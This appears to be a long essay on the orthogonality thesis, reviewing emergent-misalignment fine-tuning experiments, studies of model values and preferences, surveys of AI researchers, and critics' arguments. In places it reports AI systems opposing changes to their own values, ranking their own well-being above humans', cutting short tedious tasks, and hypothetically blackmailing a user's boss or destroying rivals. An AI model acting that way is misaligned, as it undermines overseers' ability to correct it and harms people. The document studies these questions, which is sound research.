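Malicious answers alone are poor evidence for orthogonality, because fine-tuning might have damaged a model so that it gives horrible answers without understanding the questions. Domingues and colleagues therefore measured ability separately. They took eight models that anyone can download and fine-tuned each on 13 sets of bad examples, making 104 altered models. They tested these for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out questions on the subject each model was fine-tuned on. For 12 of the 13 sets, they also trained control models on the same requests with good answers, and the controls hardly changed.

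If a model behaves badly at a rate *r* before fine-tuning and *r*′ afterwards, its shift is (*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*). For example, if a model's rate of deceptive answers rises from 50% to 70%, it has risen by 0.2 out of a possible 0.5, so the shift is 0.4. The change in ability is the average of the changes on three tests, which cover science questions, school mathematics and following instructions.

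| Model | Average shift towards bad behaviour | Change in ability (percentage points) | Change in share of coherent answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
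| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B are the clearest cases of values changing while ability stayed much the same. Ministral's values changed most, but it also lost the most ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. The last column gives reason for caution about the others, because Qwen3-8B did slightly better on the ability tests but rambled or made no sense much more often in open conversation. Domingues and colleagues count bad behaviour only among coherent answers, so gibberish doesn't explain the shifts, but this leaves a smaller and perhaps unusual set of answers.

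The researchers found no clear relationship between a model's size and how firmly it held on to good values. In the table, the 70-billion-parameter Llama changed more than the 4-billion-parameter Gemma. The two newest models changed least, but for Qwen3.8-27B this may be an unintended result of the training method. Instead of retraining whole models, the researchers trained small add-ons called adapters, which for a block of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters contain only about 1.6% as many numbers. In Qwen3.8-27B, the adapters left an important part of most layers unchanged.

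The insecure code that began this research had a weak effect here. Models trained on it gave essentially no misaligned answers on average to the eight questions that Betley's team made standard, compared with 18% for models trained on bad financial advice. The insecure-code models did become more discriminatory, but the eight questions did not detect this.

These results support the possibility claim for systems about as capable as the models tested. They provide less evidence about the equal-difficulty claim. That claim would be weaker if bad values always made a model less capable, and two of the eight models did lose ability. But any fine-tuning can make a model forget things, so a fair test would compare these losses with any in the control models.

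Researchers have also searched inside models for a separable set of values. In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, small components that pass information between the words of a text. They identified the heads whose activity best distinguished, for example, honest answers from dishonest ones, and almost silenced the top 15%. In Qwen3-8B, the share of honest answers fell from 68% to 21%. Silencing the same number of random heads reduced it only to 57%. The models predicted ordinary encyclopaedia and newspaper text as well as before.

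This looks a little like removing U from the workshop planner and leaving M in place. But the heads for honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness overlapped, so damaging one value often damaged the others. The results also varied between models. In Llama3.2-3B, silencing random heads did more damage on one of the two harmlessness tests than silencing the heads identified as important.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

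Other researchers have compared many finished models to see whether the more capable ones also behave better. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this in *Safetywashing*, using the safety benchmarks of the time, because they suspected that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. Their list of "dubious intuitive arguments" includes both Russell's point about neglected variables and the claim that smarter AIs will be more moral.

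They first combined 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into a single score for general capability. They rescaled the results so that each test had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests that varies most from one model to another. A model's capability score is the weighted sum of its rescaled results. If all 12 weights were equal, each would be 1/√12, or about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every test would score about 3.5. The actual scores ran from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.58 for Llama-3 70B and 4.85 for a large Mixtral. The capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models.

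The last step was to rank the models by capability and by score on a safety benchmark, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 on safety, the correlation is 80%. Identical rankings would give 100%, and reversed ones −100%.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
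| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 62% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user wants | −67% |

A positive figure means more capable models did better. About half of the benchmarks Ren and colleagues examined tracked capability closely. The average correlation between two ordinary capability tests was 67.5%, so ETHICS scores track general capability at least as closely as scores on one mathematics or reasoning test track scores on another.

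More capable models scored higher on ETHICS, at the top of the table, but it tests whether a model can recognise moral considerations, which a dishonest person can also do. The two benchmarks at the bottom test what models do, and more capable models did worse on them. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction between moral knowledge and behavioural tendencies, though they warn against relying on it without measuring. The evidence that more capable models behave worse is thin, because there are only two such benchmarks, the models differed little on MACHIAVELLI, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

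The TruthfulQA figure also weakens one of Ma and colleagues' findings. They used TruthfulQA to measure honesty, but a model can fail it because it lacks knowledge. When they silenced the "honesty" heads, they may have removed some of the model's knowledge without affecting any honesty it had.

### Preferences that become more coherent and more alike

An agent with final goals should at least have consistent preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, checked this in 23 models. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly made each model choose between two of them. They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

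P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models became more capable. A model choosing at random would contradict itself in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, preferring the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. The largest models did this less than 1% of the time. Their preferences between gambles also came closer to maximising expected utility.

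More capable models also agreed more with each other. Mazeika and colleagues tested models on 150 US policy proposals, and most of the models clustered together politically, in line with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias. Larger models were more opposed to gaining power by force. They were also more opposed to having their values changed, as instrumental convergence would predict.

Some of the preferences were ugly. The researchers calculated exchange rates between lives in different countries from how a model's utility grew with the number of lives saved in each. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. They also placed its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, although the model might deny such preferences if asked directly.

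Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the growing agreement arises because developers train large models on much the same text. As models learn that text better, they would agree more closely, including about its mistakes. This explanation is simpler than the one a believer in the convergence view might give, that intelligent systems discover the same moral truths. The models' dislike of coercive power fits the convergence view, but GPT-4o's exchange rate between Americans and Japanese is harder to reconcile with it.

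It is also doubtful that these preferences are goals. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found similarly consistent rankings in seven models, then tested whether the models wrote better when the reward was an outcome they ranked highly. For example, a model wrote an essay for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the essay won. The model had ranked that outcome high in some cases and low in others. Other models judged the essays without knowing which outcome each was written for. Essays and other pieces written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

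When urged to try hard, the models produced the better piece 77% of the time, so they could have done better work. When the sponsor's cause was generally harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work done with no cause. Their conduct therefore reflected some values, perhaps ones learned in safety training, but not their own stated rankings. This makes most of the preferences in *Utility Engineering* look more like opinions than final goals.

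Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, avoided part of this problem by making 20 models carry out whichever task they chose. More capable models again had stronger and more consistent preferences. They were also more inclined to cut short tedious work, such as alphabetizing words, than creative work. The models had similar tastes in questions. They preferred questions that let them be helpful and avoided ones that might lead to harm, as their developers would wish. But they also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear, more than twice as strongly as they avoided harmful questions.

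The researchers think training objectives do not easily explain many of these preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. The finding fits the practical claim, because as the models improved, they acquired firmer preferences that nobody had asked for. But the preferences are mostly harmless, and we can't infer much about how a model would treat people from its dislike of alphabetical order.

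*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) finds that, in decisions with uncertain outcomes, preferences inferred from a language model's choices describe its later actions substantially better than its stated preferences do.

### Measuring values across model sizes

If intelligence drew models towards good values, larger models might also come to resemble morally thoughtful people. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 106 models and found that the leading ones tended to resemble one another, but not the average person. They sorted the human respondents into five types. Of the 12 leading commercial models they describe in detail, nine were closest to the rarest type, which makes up about 10% of people and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Only one of ten smaller, openly available models was closest to it.

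The commercial models' mean distance from the human average was also 87% greater than a typical person's, compared with 43% for the smaller models. The average person may not be a good moral standard, so this doesn't make the commercial models worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to training that rewards the values people most like to endorse. Commercial and open models also differ in many ways besides size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of intelligence.

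In the same study, Zhang and colleagues tested reasoning more directly by comparing models' immediate answers with their answers after step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning moved the answers slightly towards hedonism and achievement, and had little effect on universalism and benevolence, the values most concerned with others. The test gave no sign that longer reasoning increased the weight these models gave to other people's welfare, though a Kantian could object that a few paragraphs of reasoning about a survey question is hardly moral reflection.

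Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether people and language models confuse different kinds of value. They wrote 68 sentences about good and bad deeds, with varying numbers of grammatical mistakes, and asked people and models to rate the morality and grammar of each. The correlation between the two ratings was only 0.05 for people, but 0.46 for the model Qwen2.5 7B. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages.

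The model confused monetary value with morality even more. When a sentence about a deed mentioned an object in the background, such as a watch, the model's estimate of the object's value had a correlation of 0.73 with its moral rating of the deed and only 0.24 with the object's actual price. Its moral ratings were almost identical to people's, which suggests that morality mostly affected the other judgments rather than the reverse. When the researchers reversed the model's internal direction for morality, its judgments of grammar and price improved.

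This result makes a language model look quite unlike the workshop planner, because its moral evaluations affect its factual judgments, as sometimes happens in people. But the number of parameters made almost no difference, so there is no sign that larger models mix the two more or less than smaller ones. Some commercial models also kept morality and grammar apart, which suggests that language models don't have to confuse them. And rating a deed as wrong may not affect what the model does.

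All such measurements depend on wording. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeats an earlier experiment in which OpenAI's models had to decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The original wording could make models that reason at length seem more willing to make the sacrifice. When the question described the case without naming it and no longer asked for advice, GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, chose the sacrifice 99% to 100% of the time, just as the reasoning models did.

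### Capability or shared training?

A correlation between capability and good conduct would not show that one causes the other. If large companies made all the capable models and also paid for careful safety training, while small companies could afford neither, capability and good conduct would rise together even if intelligence had no effect on values. Training on the same text could produce the same pattern, because a larger model learns more from it, including what people approve of.

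Separating these explanations requires changing a model's training while holding its capability steady. The experiments on emergent misalignment come close to this, because the same model, with nearly the same test scores, behaved well or badly depending on whether it was trained on good or bad answers about cars. This is better evidence for the practical claim than the correlations are against it. An even better test would train equally capable models from scratch on very different bodies of writing and check whether they still agreed on any moral questions.

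Models are also imperfect at judging what people value. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models estimate a person's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels, for example by judging how much the person would pay. No single utility function could closely reproduce the answers. Better models may well improve at this, but estimating accurately what someone wants does not require caring about it.

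The evidence is more favorable to the view that human text gives a model decent values to begin with. Before it was trained on wrong answers, the version of GPT-4o without safety training gave misaligned answers to only 7% of Wang and colleagues' prompts, all in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Most of its good conduct must have come from human writing or from its training to be helpful. This is a real objection to the idea that developers draw a model's values at random. But the good conduct came from training, not from capability, and the model lost it when it was trained on wrong answers.

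## What surveys and interviews show about acceptance, 2009 to 2026

Nobody appears to have published a survey on whether AI researchers, alignment researchers or philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis. Researchers have answered many survey questions about when human-level AI will arrive, how dangerous it might be and how much work should go into making it safe. People who say that experts accept the thesis are relying on their own impressions or on answers to other questions.

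### Russell's argument as a survey question

The closest repeated question comes from AI Impacts, where Katja Grace and her colleagues have surveyed authors from leading machine learning conferences four times. Researchers answered the fourth survey in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| Survey | Researchers | Response rate | Want AI safety research to have more priority |
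|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 72% |

The 2024 response rate counts all 2,052 replies, including those from people the team invited by mistake and later removed. Each person saw only some of the questions, so the last column is based on fewer people, for example 167 in 2016 and 1,329 in 2023.

In the first three surveys, some participants read a summary of Russell's argument in his own words. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the full text. Russell first argues that the main worry about highly advanced AI is its ability to make good decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". He then claims that the machine's utility function may not match human values, which are hard to pin down, and that any sufficiently capable machine will try to stay in existence and acquire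 resources, because both help with its assigned task. He adds that an optimiser often pushes neglected variables to extreme values, and compares the result to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which people get exactly what they ask for.

Participants said whether the argument points at an important problem and, compared with other problems in AI, how valuable it is to work on that problem today and how hard it is. In 2022 they answered as follows.

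| Importance | Value of working on it today | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem: 4% | Much less valuable: 10% | Much easier: 5% |
| Not important: 14% | Less valuable: 30% | Easier: 9% |
| Moderately important: 24% | As valuable: 33% | As hard: 29% |
| Very important: 37% | More valuable: 19% | Harder: 31% |
| Among the most important in the field: 21% | Much more valuable: 8% | Much harder: 26% |

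Among respondents, 58% thought the problem at least very important and 57% thought it harder than other problems, but only 27% thought it more valuable to work on. The 2023 answers were similar. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 54% thought the problem at least very important and 57% thought it harder than others, but most again did not think it more valuable to work on today.

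The larger change came earlier, between 2016 and 2022. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), about two thirds of researchers thought the problem at least moderately important, and a third thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems. By 2022 those shares had risen to 82% and 60%.

The 2022 survey closed in August, about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By October 2023, the forecast date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people had moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. But the share who thought Russell's problem at least very important fell by four percentage points, which could easily be chance if about as many people answered this question as the one on safety research. Bengio and Hinton changed their minds in much the same way.

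Support for safety research had already risen before ChatGPT. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, found that 68% wanted AI safety to have more priority. The survey described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, which someone could support without having any opinion about superintelligence.

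### What an answer about importance reveals

Russell's argument depends on the practical claim, although the summary does not state it. If a sufficiently capable machine would work out what was right and correct its own utility function, the mismatch in the first step would do no lasting harm. Anyone confident that this would happen should therefore answer "not a real problem", but only 4% of respondents did so in 2022.

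The other 96% do not necessarily accept the practical claim, because someone who expects greater intelligence to lead to good values could also call the problem important. Such a person might worry about machines that can do damage before they are intelligent enough to have good values. They might also have present systems in mind, since the story of King Midas fits the boat that circled the lagoon as well as a superintelligence. The summary includes instrumental convergence too, so a person might agree with only one half of it.

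Other people accept the practical claim but think the problem is unimportant. They may expect advanced AI to be a century away, or think, as LeCun does, that engineers will correct bad objectives as they find them. Researchers' answers suggest that many of them reason this way, because far more called the problem important than thought it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

The 2023 survey, in which 54% of researchers called the problem at least very important, is compatible with either a large majority or a minority accepting the practical claim. Suppose that 60% of researchers who accept the claim call the problem at least very important, and 5% of those who reject it do. Then about 89% of researchers must accept the claim to produce the overall figure of 54%. If the two rates are instead 90% and 30%, only 40% accept it. These rates are invented for illustration, because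 nobody has measured the real ones.

The word "important" is also ambiguous. The LessWrong post *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* expresses disbelief that so few researchers put the problem among the most important in the field. A reader replied that a problem is important only if someone has a reasonable way to attack it, however serious its consequences. Scientists often use the word this way when choosing what to work on. A researcher who does so and sees no promising approach to alignment might rate the problem's importance low while agreeing with every step of Russell's argument.

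Grace and her colleagues have become more careful about what the question measures. In their January 2024 preprint, they called its subject "the alignment problem", but in the journal version (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) they call it Russell's description of a key concern with highly advanced AI. The new name is better because the argument contains more than one claim, and a respondent can react to any of them.

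### Badly set goals, power and misunderstandings

The 2023 and 2024 surveys also asked how much concern various possible developments over the next thirty years deserved. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the 2024 results, says that 46% of researchers felt substantial or extreme concern about powerful AI with badly set goals. More worried about false information such as deepfakes (83%) and large-scale manipulation of public opinion (77%).

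The phrase "badly set goals" fits the practical claim quite well, since it suggests that a powerful machine keeps whatever goals its makers give it, including the wrong ones. But the 54% who were less concerned need not disagree with that claim. Grace and colleagues note that people may worry about a scenario because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that the answers do not show which. A researcher may be sure that a machine with bad goals would be terrible and still expect developers to set the goals properly.

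In another set of questions in 2023, about 650 researchers judged how likely it was that at least some of the best AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. Of these researchers, 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. The median researcher rated only one trait, taking actions to gain power, below an even chance.

These answers suggest that many researchers accept one part of the case for danger, that capable machines will reach their goals in ways nobody planned. They are less convinced of another part, the prediction from instrumental convergence that machines will seek power. Someone who doubts that prediction can still accept orthogonality, as Pinker more or less does.

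In 2023, 55% of researchers asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research. About the same share thought Russell's problem was at least very important. Different random groups answered the two questions, but with shares this large, many researchers probably hold both opinions.

In 2016, 74 researchers described in their own words what they thought people misunderstood about AI. AI Impacts sorted the replies into categories, some replies into more than one. The largest category, with 13 replies, was that people underestimate how far away human-level AI is at the present rate of progress. Another 11 replies said that people expect AI to control us or come into conflict with us, and six said that people expect it to be human-like or sentient. Only four said that people wrongly equate intelligence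 with something else. This category is the closest to the orthogonality thesis, but Pinker and Bostrom could both have made that complaint. None of the categories suggests that researchers thought the public had overlooked the good values that intelligence would bring.

Estimates of the overall danger are even weaker evidence of acceptance of the thesis, since an estimate can double merely because people expect superhuman machines sooner. According to Portfolio, the median researcher in 2024 gave a 10% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, up from 5% in 2023.

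### Who answered, and how much the wording mattered

In 2023, 15% of the researchers invited replied, and 54% of those who answered Russell's question thought his problem at least very important. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 8%, if no one who didn't reply held that view, to about 93%, if all of them did.

Neither extreme is plausible, because response rates differed between groups of researchers, such as junior and senior authors, by a factor of at most about 1.5. If people who thought the problem very important were 1.5 times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true figure would be about 44%. If everyone else were 1.5 times as likely to reply as they were, it would be about 64%. A bias of this size could change whether a majority held this opinion, but the opinion would still be common.

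Grace and colleagues described the survey only vaguely in their emails so that opinions about risk would not affect who took part. They also offered $50 after a trial showed that payment raised the response rate. More than 90% of people who saw a given question answered it. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, which suggests that the sample was not mostly campaigners.

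It also means that about 90% had not thought about the subject at length, so their answers may be first reactions to a paragraph by a well-known computer scientist. The researchers who had thought more about it gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. This doesn't show that more thought would raise the others' estimates, because people who find the danger plausible have more reason to think about it.

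The survey team invited people who publish papers, collecting their names from conferences and journals. Portfolio reports that the team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies have published less at these venues in recent years. The surveys may therefore be least informative about the views of the people who decide how the most capable systems are trained.

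Small changes in wording can greatly change survey answers. In 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2098, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Question order and differences between the definitions may explain part of the gap, but the rest is unexplained.

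In 2023, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something comparable. Other researchers were asked only about cases where this happened because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. AI Impacts had found the same pattern in 2022 and suggested that it might be noise, or that a more detailed story seems more believable. Noise is a less likely explanation for the 2023 result because the sample was much larger, though the means were closer together, at 16% and 19%.

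Press criticism has concentrated on the extinction numbers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* begins with the headlines that followed the 2023 survey, variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. AI Impacts replies in its methods *FAQ* that everyone who completed the survey considered such outcomes in two ways, and that all four versions of the question gave similar answers. This is a good defence of the extinction estimates. Russell's argument, however, appeared in only one form, so it is unknown how the answers would change if the summary left out King Midas or separated the claim about values from the claim about survival.

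Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, that asked an open question about their greatest concern instead of offering a list. Only 3% named existential risk. The two results are compatible, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes. But the contrast suggests that many researchers take the problem of bad goals seriously when asked about it, and do not often think of it unprompted.

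### Talking to researchers

Interviews avoid some of these difficulties because an interviewer can ask what a person means. In 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about risks from advanced AI, explained the arguments to them and recorded their objections. One objection was that a sufficiently advanced system would understand what people want.

This objection could mean two things. Some researchers may mean that a system that understands our wishes will therefore share them, which would deny the practical claim. Others may mean only that developers can tell such a system to do what people want and it will understand the instruction. The second reading is close to Russell's own proposal, and it assumes that the goal of satisfying people must come from developers. Counting everyone who made the objection as an opponent of orthogonality would therefore exaggerate the opposition.

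When Gates contacted the researchers again five or six months later, about half of those who replied said that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This suggests that many AI researchers did not have settled opinions on the subject in 2022. If a single conversation can change their views, a survey taken before it will produce different results from one taken afterwards. The follow-up relied on self-reports, though, and a researcher who says that a conversation affected their beliefs has not necessarily accepted any particular argument.

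Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, covered both opinions and knowledge. Field found two clusters of experts, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The clusters disagreed about how much AI safety matters, but this disagreement does not separate supporters of the orthogonality thesis from opponents. Someone who sees AI as a tool can accept the thesis, because a tool does what its user wants whether the user is kind or cruel. Seeing AI as an uncontrollable agent makes the thesis more alarming but does not make it more likely to be true.

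Field also found that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21%, or about 23 of 111 people, had heard of instrumental convergence. Bostrom presented instrumental convergence and orthogonality in the same paper, so there is little reason to expect that the second term was much better known. People may believe an idea without having heard the term for it, and Russell explained most of the argument without using either term. Still, it is hard to call a thesis widely accepted among AI experts if most of them could not say what it is and, at most, would accept it once someone explained it.

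### Estimating what philosophers think

Philosophers have not been polled on the thesis either, but they have been on two of the ideas behind it. David Chalmers and David Bourget ran the PhilPapers Surveys of professional philosophers in 2009 and 2020. The table gives the share of respondents who accepted or leaned towards each view. The rest were undecided or gave another answer.

| View | 2009 | 2020 |
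|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 56% | 62% |
| Moral anti-realism | 28% | 26% |
| Motivational internalism | 35% | 41% |
| Motivational externalism | 30% | 39% |

One could try to estimate support for orthogonality from these figures. A philosopher who thinks that intelligence leads to good values presumably accepts both realism (there are moral facts) and internalism (knowing them motivates people to act). If the two views are independent, about 25% of philosophers accepted both in 2020 (0.62 × 0.41). The other 75% rejected at least one or had no firm view, and by this reasoning could count as supporters of the thesis.

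The first difficulty is that the two views need not be independent. Since 62% and 41% add to 103%, at least 3% of philosophers accepted both, and as many as 41% could have. Support for orthogonality could then be anywhere from 59% to 97%. The overlap may well be smaller than 25%, because a familiar argument for anti-realism begins with internalism. If moral judgments motivate people by themselves and ordinary beliefs do not, moral judgments look less like beliefs about facts.

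A philosopher who accepts both realism and internalism can also accept the thesis, because ruling out a superintelligent paperclip maximiser requires other claims as well. If one in ten of the philosophers who accept both views also believed those other claims, opponents of the thesis would make up 2.5% of philosophers rather than 25%. The figure of one in ten is a guess, and the surveys contain no better estimate.

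Some people who do not hold both views might still reject the thesis. Petersen argues that a machine would have to reason its way to a coherent goal, and Mitchell doubts that general intelligence can exist without human values. Neither position relies on moral realism, so an anti-realist could agree with either, but the calculation would count that person as a supporter of orthogonality.

Few of the philosophers who answered in 2009 can have had any opinion of the thesis, because Bostrom did not name it until 2012. Yet by this calculation about 20% of them opposed it, compared with 25% in 2020, which would mean that opposition grew by a quarter as the thesis became better known. The calculation would have given the same results if nobody had ever written about superintelligence.

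## Who still rejects the premise, and on what grounds

Surveys don't show how many people reject the orthogonality thesis, but several who do have explained their reasons at length. Some are academic moral realists. Others study evolution, work in the AI industry or belong to the movement to speed up technology, and most of this second group don't expect a machine to reason its way to moral truth. The critics object to different claims, and some who say they reject orthogonality accept Bostrom's version of it.

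### Minds that evolved together with their values

Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel published *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* in August 2026. One of his examples is an animal that spits out a bitter berry. Natural selection would eventually eliminate animals that swallowed poisonous berries, but taste protects the animal before the berry can do any harm. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms "vicarious selectors" because they stand in for natural selection. Heylighen thinks animals have a vast number of them, and that they affect what an animal notices as well as what it does. For example, a bat's echolocation sorts whatever is ahead into prey, obstacles and free space.

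Heylighen argues that any mind needs values in order to think, because of what AI researchers call the frame problem. An agent can't examine every sequence of events that might matter. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts about 60 turns, which gives 30^60, or roughly 4 × 10^88, possible games. Situations outside chess have no such limit. An agent that built a neutral model of the world and then applied a utility function to every possible plan would never act. Values solve the problem by determining what the agent can ignore.

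This argument comes close to denying the possibility claim, because it would apply to any machine with a single fixed goal, including the workshop planner once it left the workshop. Heylighen thinks a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have to list every conceivable obstacle, including hurricanes, termites and software bugs, and could never finish the list.

His chess example works against him, however. Chess programs beat every human player while pursuing one rigid goal. They cope with the enormous number of possible games by estimating which positions tend to lead to a win and concentrating on the promising moves. The goal of winning, not human morality, determines what is relevant. Heylighen defines values broadly, as systematic preferences, so he could say that a chess program has them, but a paperclip maximiser could have them in the same sense. It would learn to notice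 wire and ignore whatever doesn't affect making paperclips. The frame problem shows that an intelligent agent needs some way of telling what matters, but people need not be among the things that matter to it. A paperclip maximiser also wouldn't need a complete list of obstacles, since people build factories without one.

Heylighen's argument about language models is stronger. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will far more likely answer that this is wrong than that it is a type of motor sport, because of what the people who wrote its training text believed. Asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production, it will suggest machinery and materials. He writes that it won't suggest using human flesh, unless perhaps its training text included the commentaries on Bostrom. He is denying at least part of the practical claim, since on his view a model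 acquires ordinary decency as it learns to predict human writing.

The experiments on emergent misalignment support Heylighen up to a point. GPT-4o behaved decently until researchers trained it further on bad advice about cars. Heylighen concedes that models can exploit loopholes in their rewards and that users can persuade them to bypass their safety training. He adds that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss. He wants developers to train models against such behaviour, which they wouldn't need to do if the values in human writing were enough to prevent it.

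He also says that AI systems have no drives of their own and take their goals from their users, so they have no reason to want to dominate us. Pinker and LeCun had used a similar argument. His argument fits poorly with the rest of his case, because a system that takes its goals from users can apply the same intelligence to a nurse's goals or a terrorist's.

### Nick Land and the will to think

The philosopher Nick Land has influenced many accelerationists, who want technological change to go faster and some of whom would welcome machines that replaced us. He accepts instrumental convergence, but also claims that means such as self-preservation, resources and greater intelligence are the only real purposes. "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental ..." he writes, in a passage Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*. Hypertrophy means overgrowth.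 For example, a taste for sugar presumably began as a way of getting enough energy, and people now eat sweets for pleasure. Land expects the drive towards greater intelligence to outgrow all the others in the same way.

Pollack finds the sentence about nature plausible but draws a different conclusion. If evolution produced all our values and nothing stands above nature, then no purpose has special authority, and people may choose whatever goals they like. He might choose the health and happiness of human societies, or to love his neighbour. This is a good answer to Land, because a value can begin as a means and still become a final goal. Couples who use contraception, for example, evidently want sex for reasons other than reproduction. Land's history of values therefore does not show which means will become final goals, and a machine built to make paperclips for a stationery company might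 come to have making them as a final goal.

Land's other argument is about what he calls the will to think. He adapts a thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values, in ways he could not foresee without taking it. Land thinks that refusing the pill means trusting something more than intelligence. He argues that anyone who defends the refusal with reasons is already relying on thought, and so undermines their own position. He expects minds that put thinking first to defeat minds that don't in the long run.

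One reader pointed out that Gandhi has more than two options, since he could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first try to work out what it would mean to preserve his values. Refusing the pill also isn't self-defeating. Gandhi can trust his reasoning about what the pill might do while caring about something other than reasoning, just as a gambler can trust arithmetic completely, use it to work out the odds, and decide to keep his money.

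### Would a superintelligence find paperclips boring?

The pseudonymous writer Lumpenspace defended a more careful version of Land's position in April 2026. In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, he grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist and that intelligence does not imply human morality. He denies that such a simple goal would survive realistic training, self-modification and competition. A superintelligence that wanted paperclips would have to keep translating the human concept of a paperclip into the terms of its improving physics, and go on valuing paperclips after learning that it did so only because of an accident in its training. It would also have to turn down changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable, while fending off rivals whose only goal was to become more capable. Lumpenspace thinks all this would put it at a disadvantage, which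 over time would decide which systems win.

Suppose, for illustration, that a mind that wants only intelligence becomes 10% more capable every year, while a paperclip maximiser manages 9% because of its extra burden. If they start equal, the first mind will be about 2.5 times as capable after 100 years and 96 times as capable after 500. But if the maximiser starts out 100 times as capable, its rival needs just over 500 years to catch up, and the maximiser can use that time to destroy it. The burden might also be close to zero, because a patient maximiser could spend centuries gaining power and start making paperclips only once it had no rivals. Lumpenspace knows this reply and answers that a machine's motives must also hold up as it reflects and its picture of the world changes, which the reply doesn't show.

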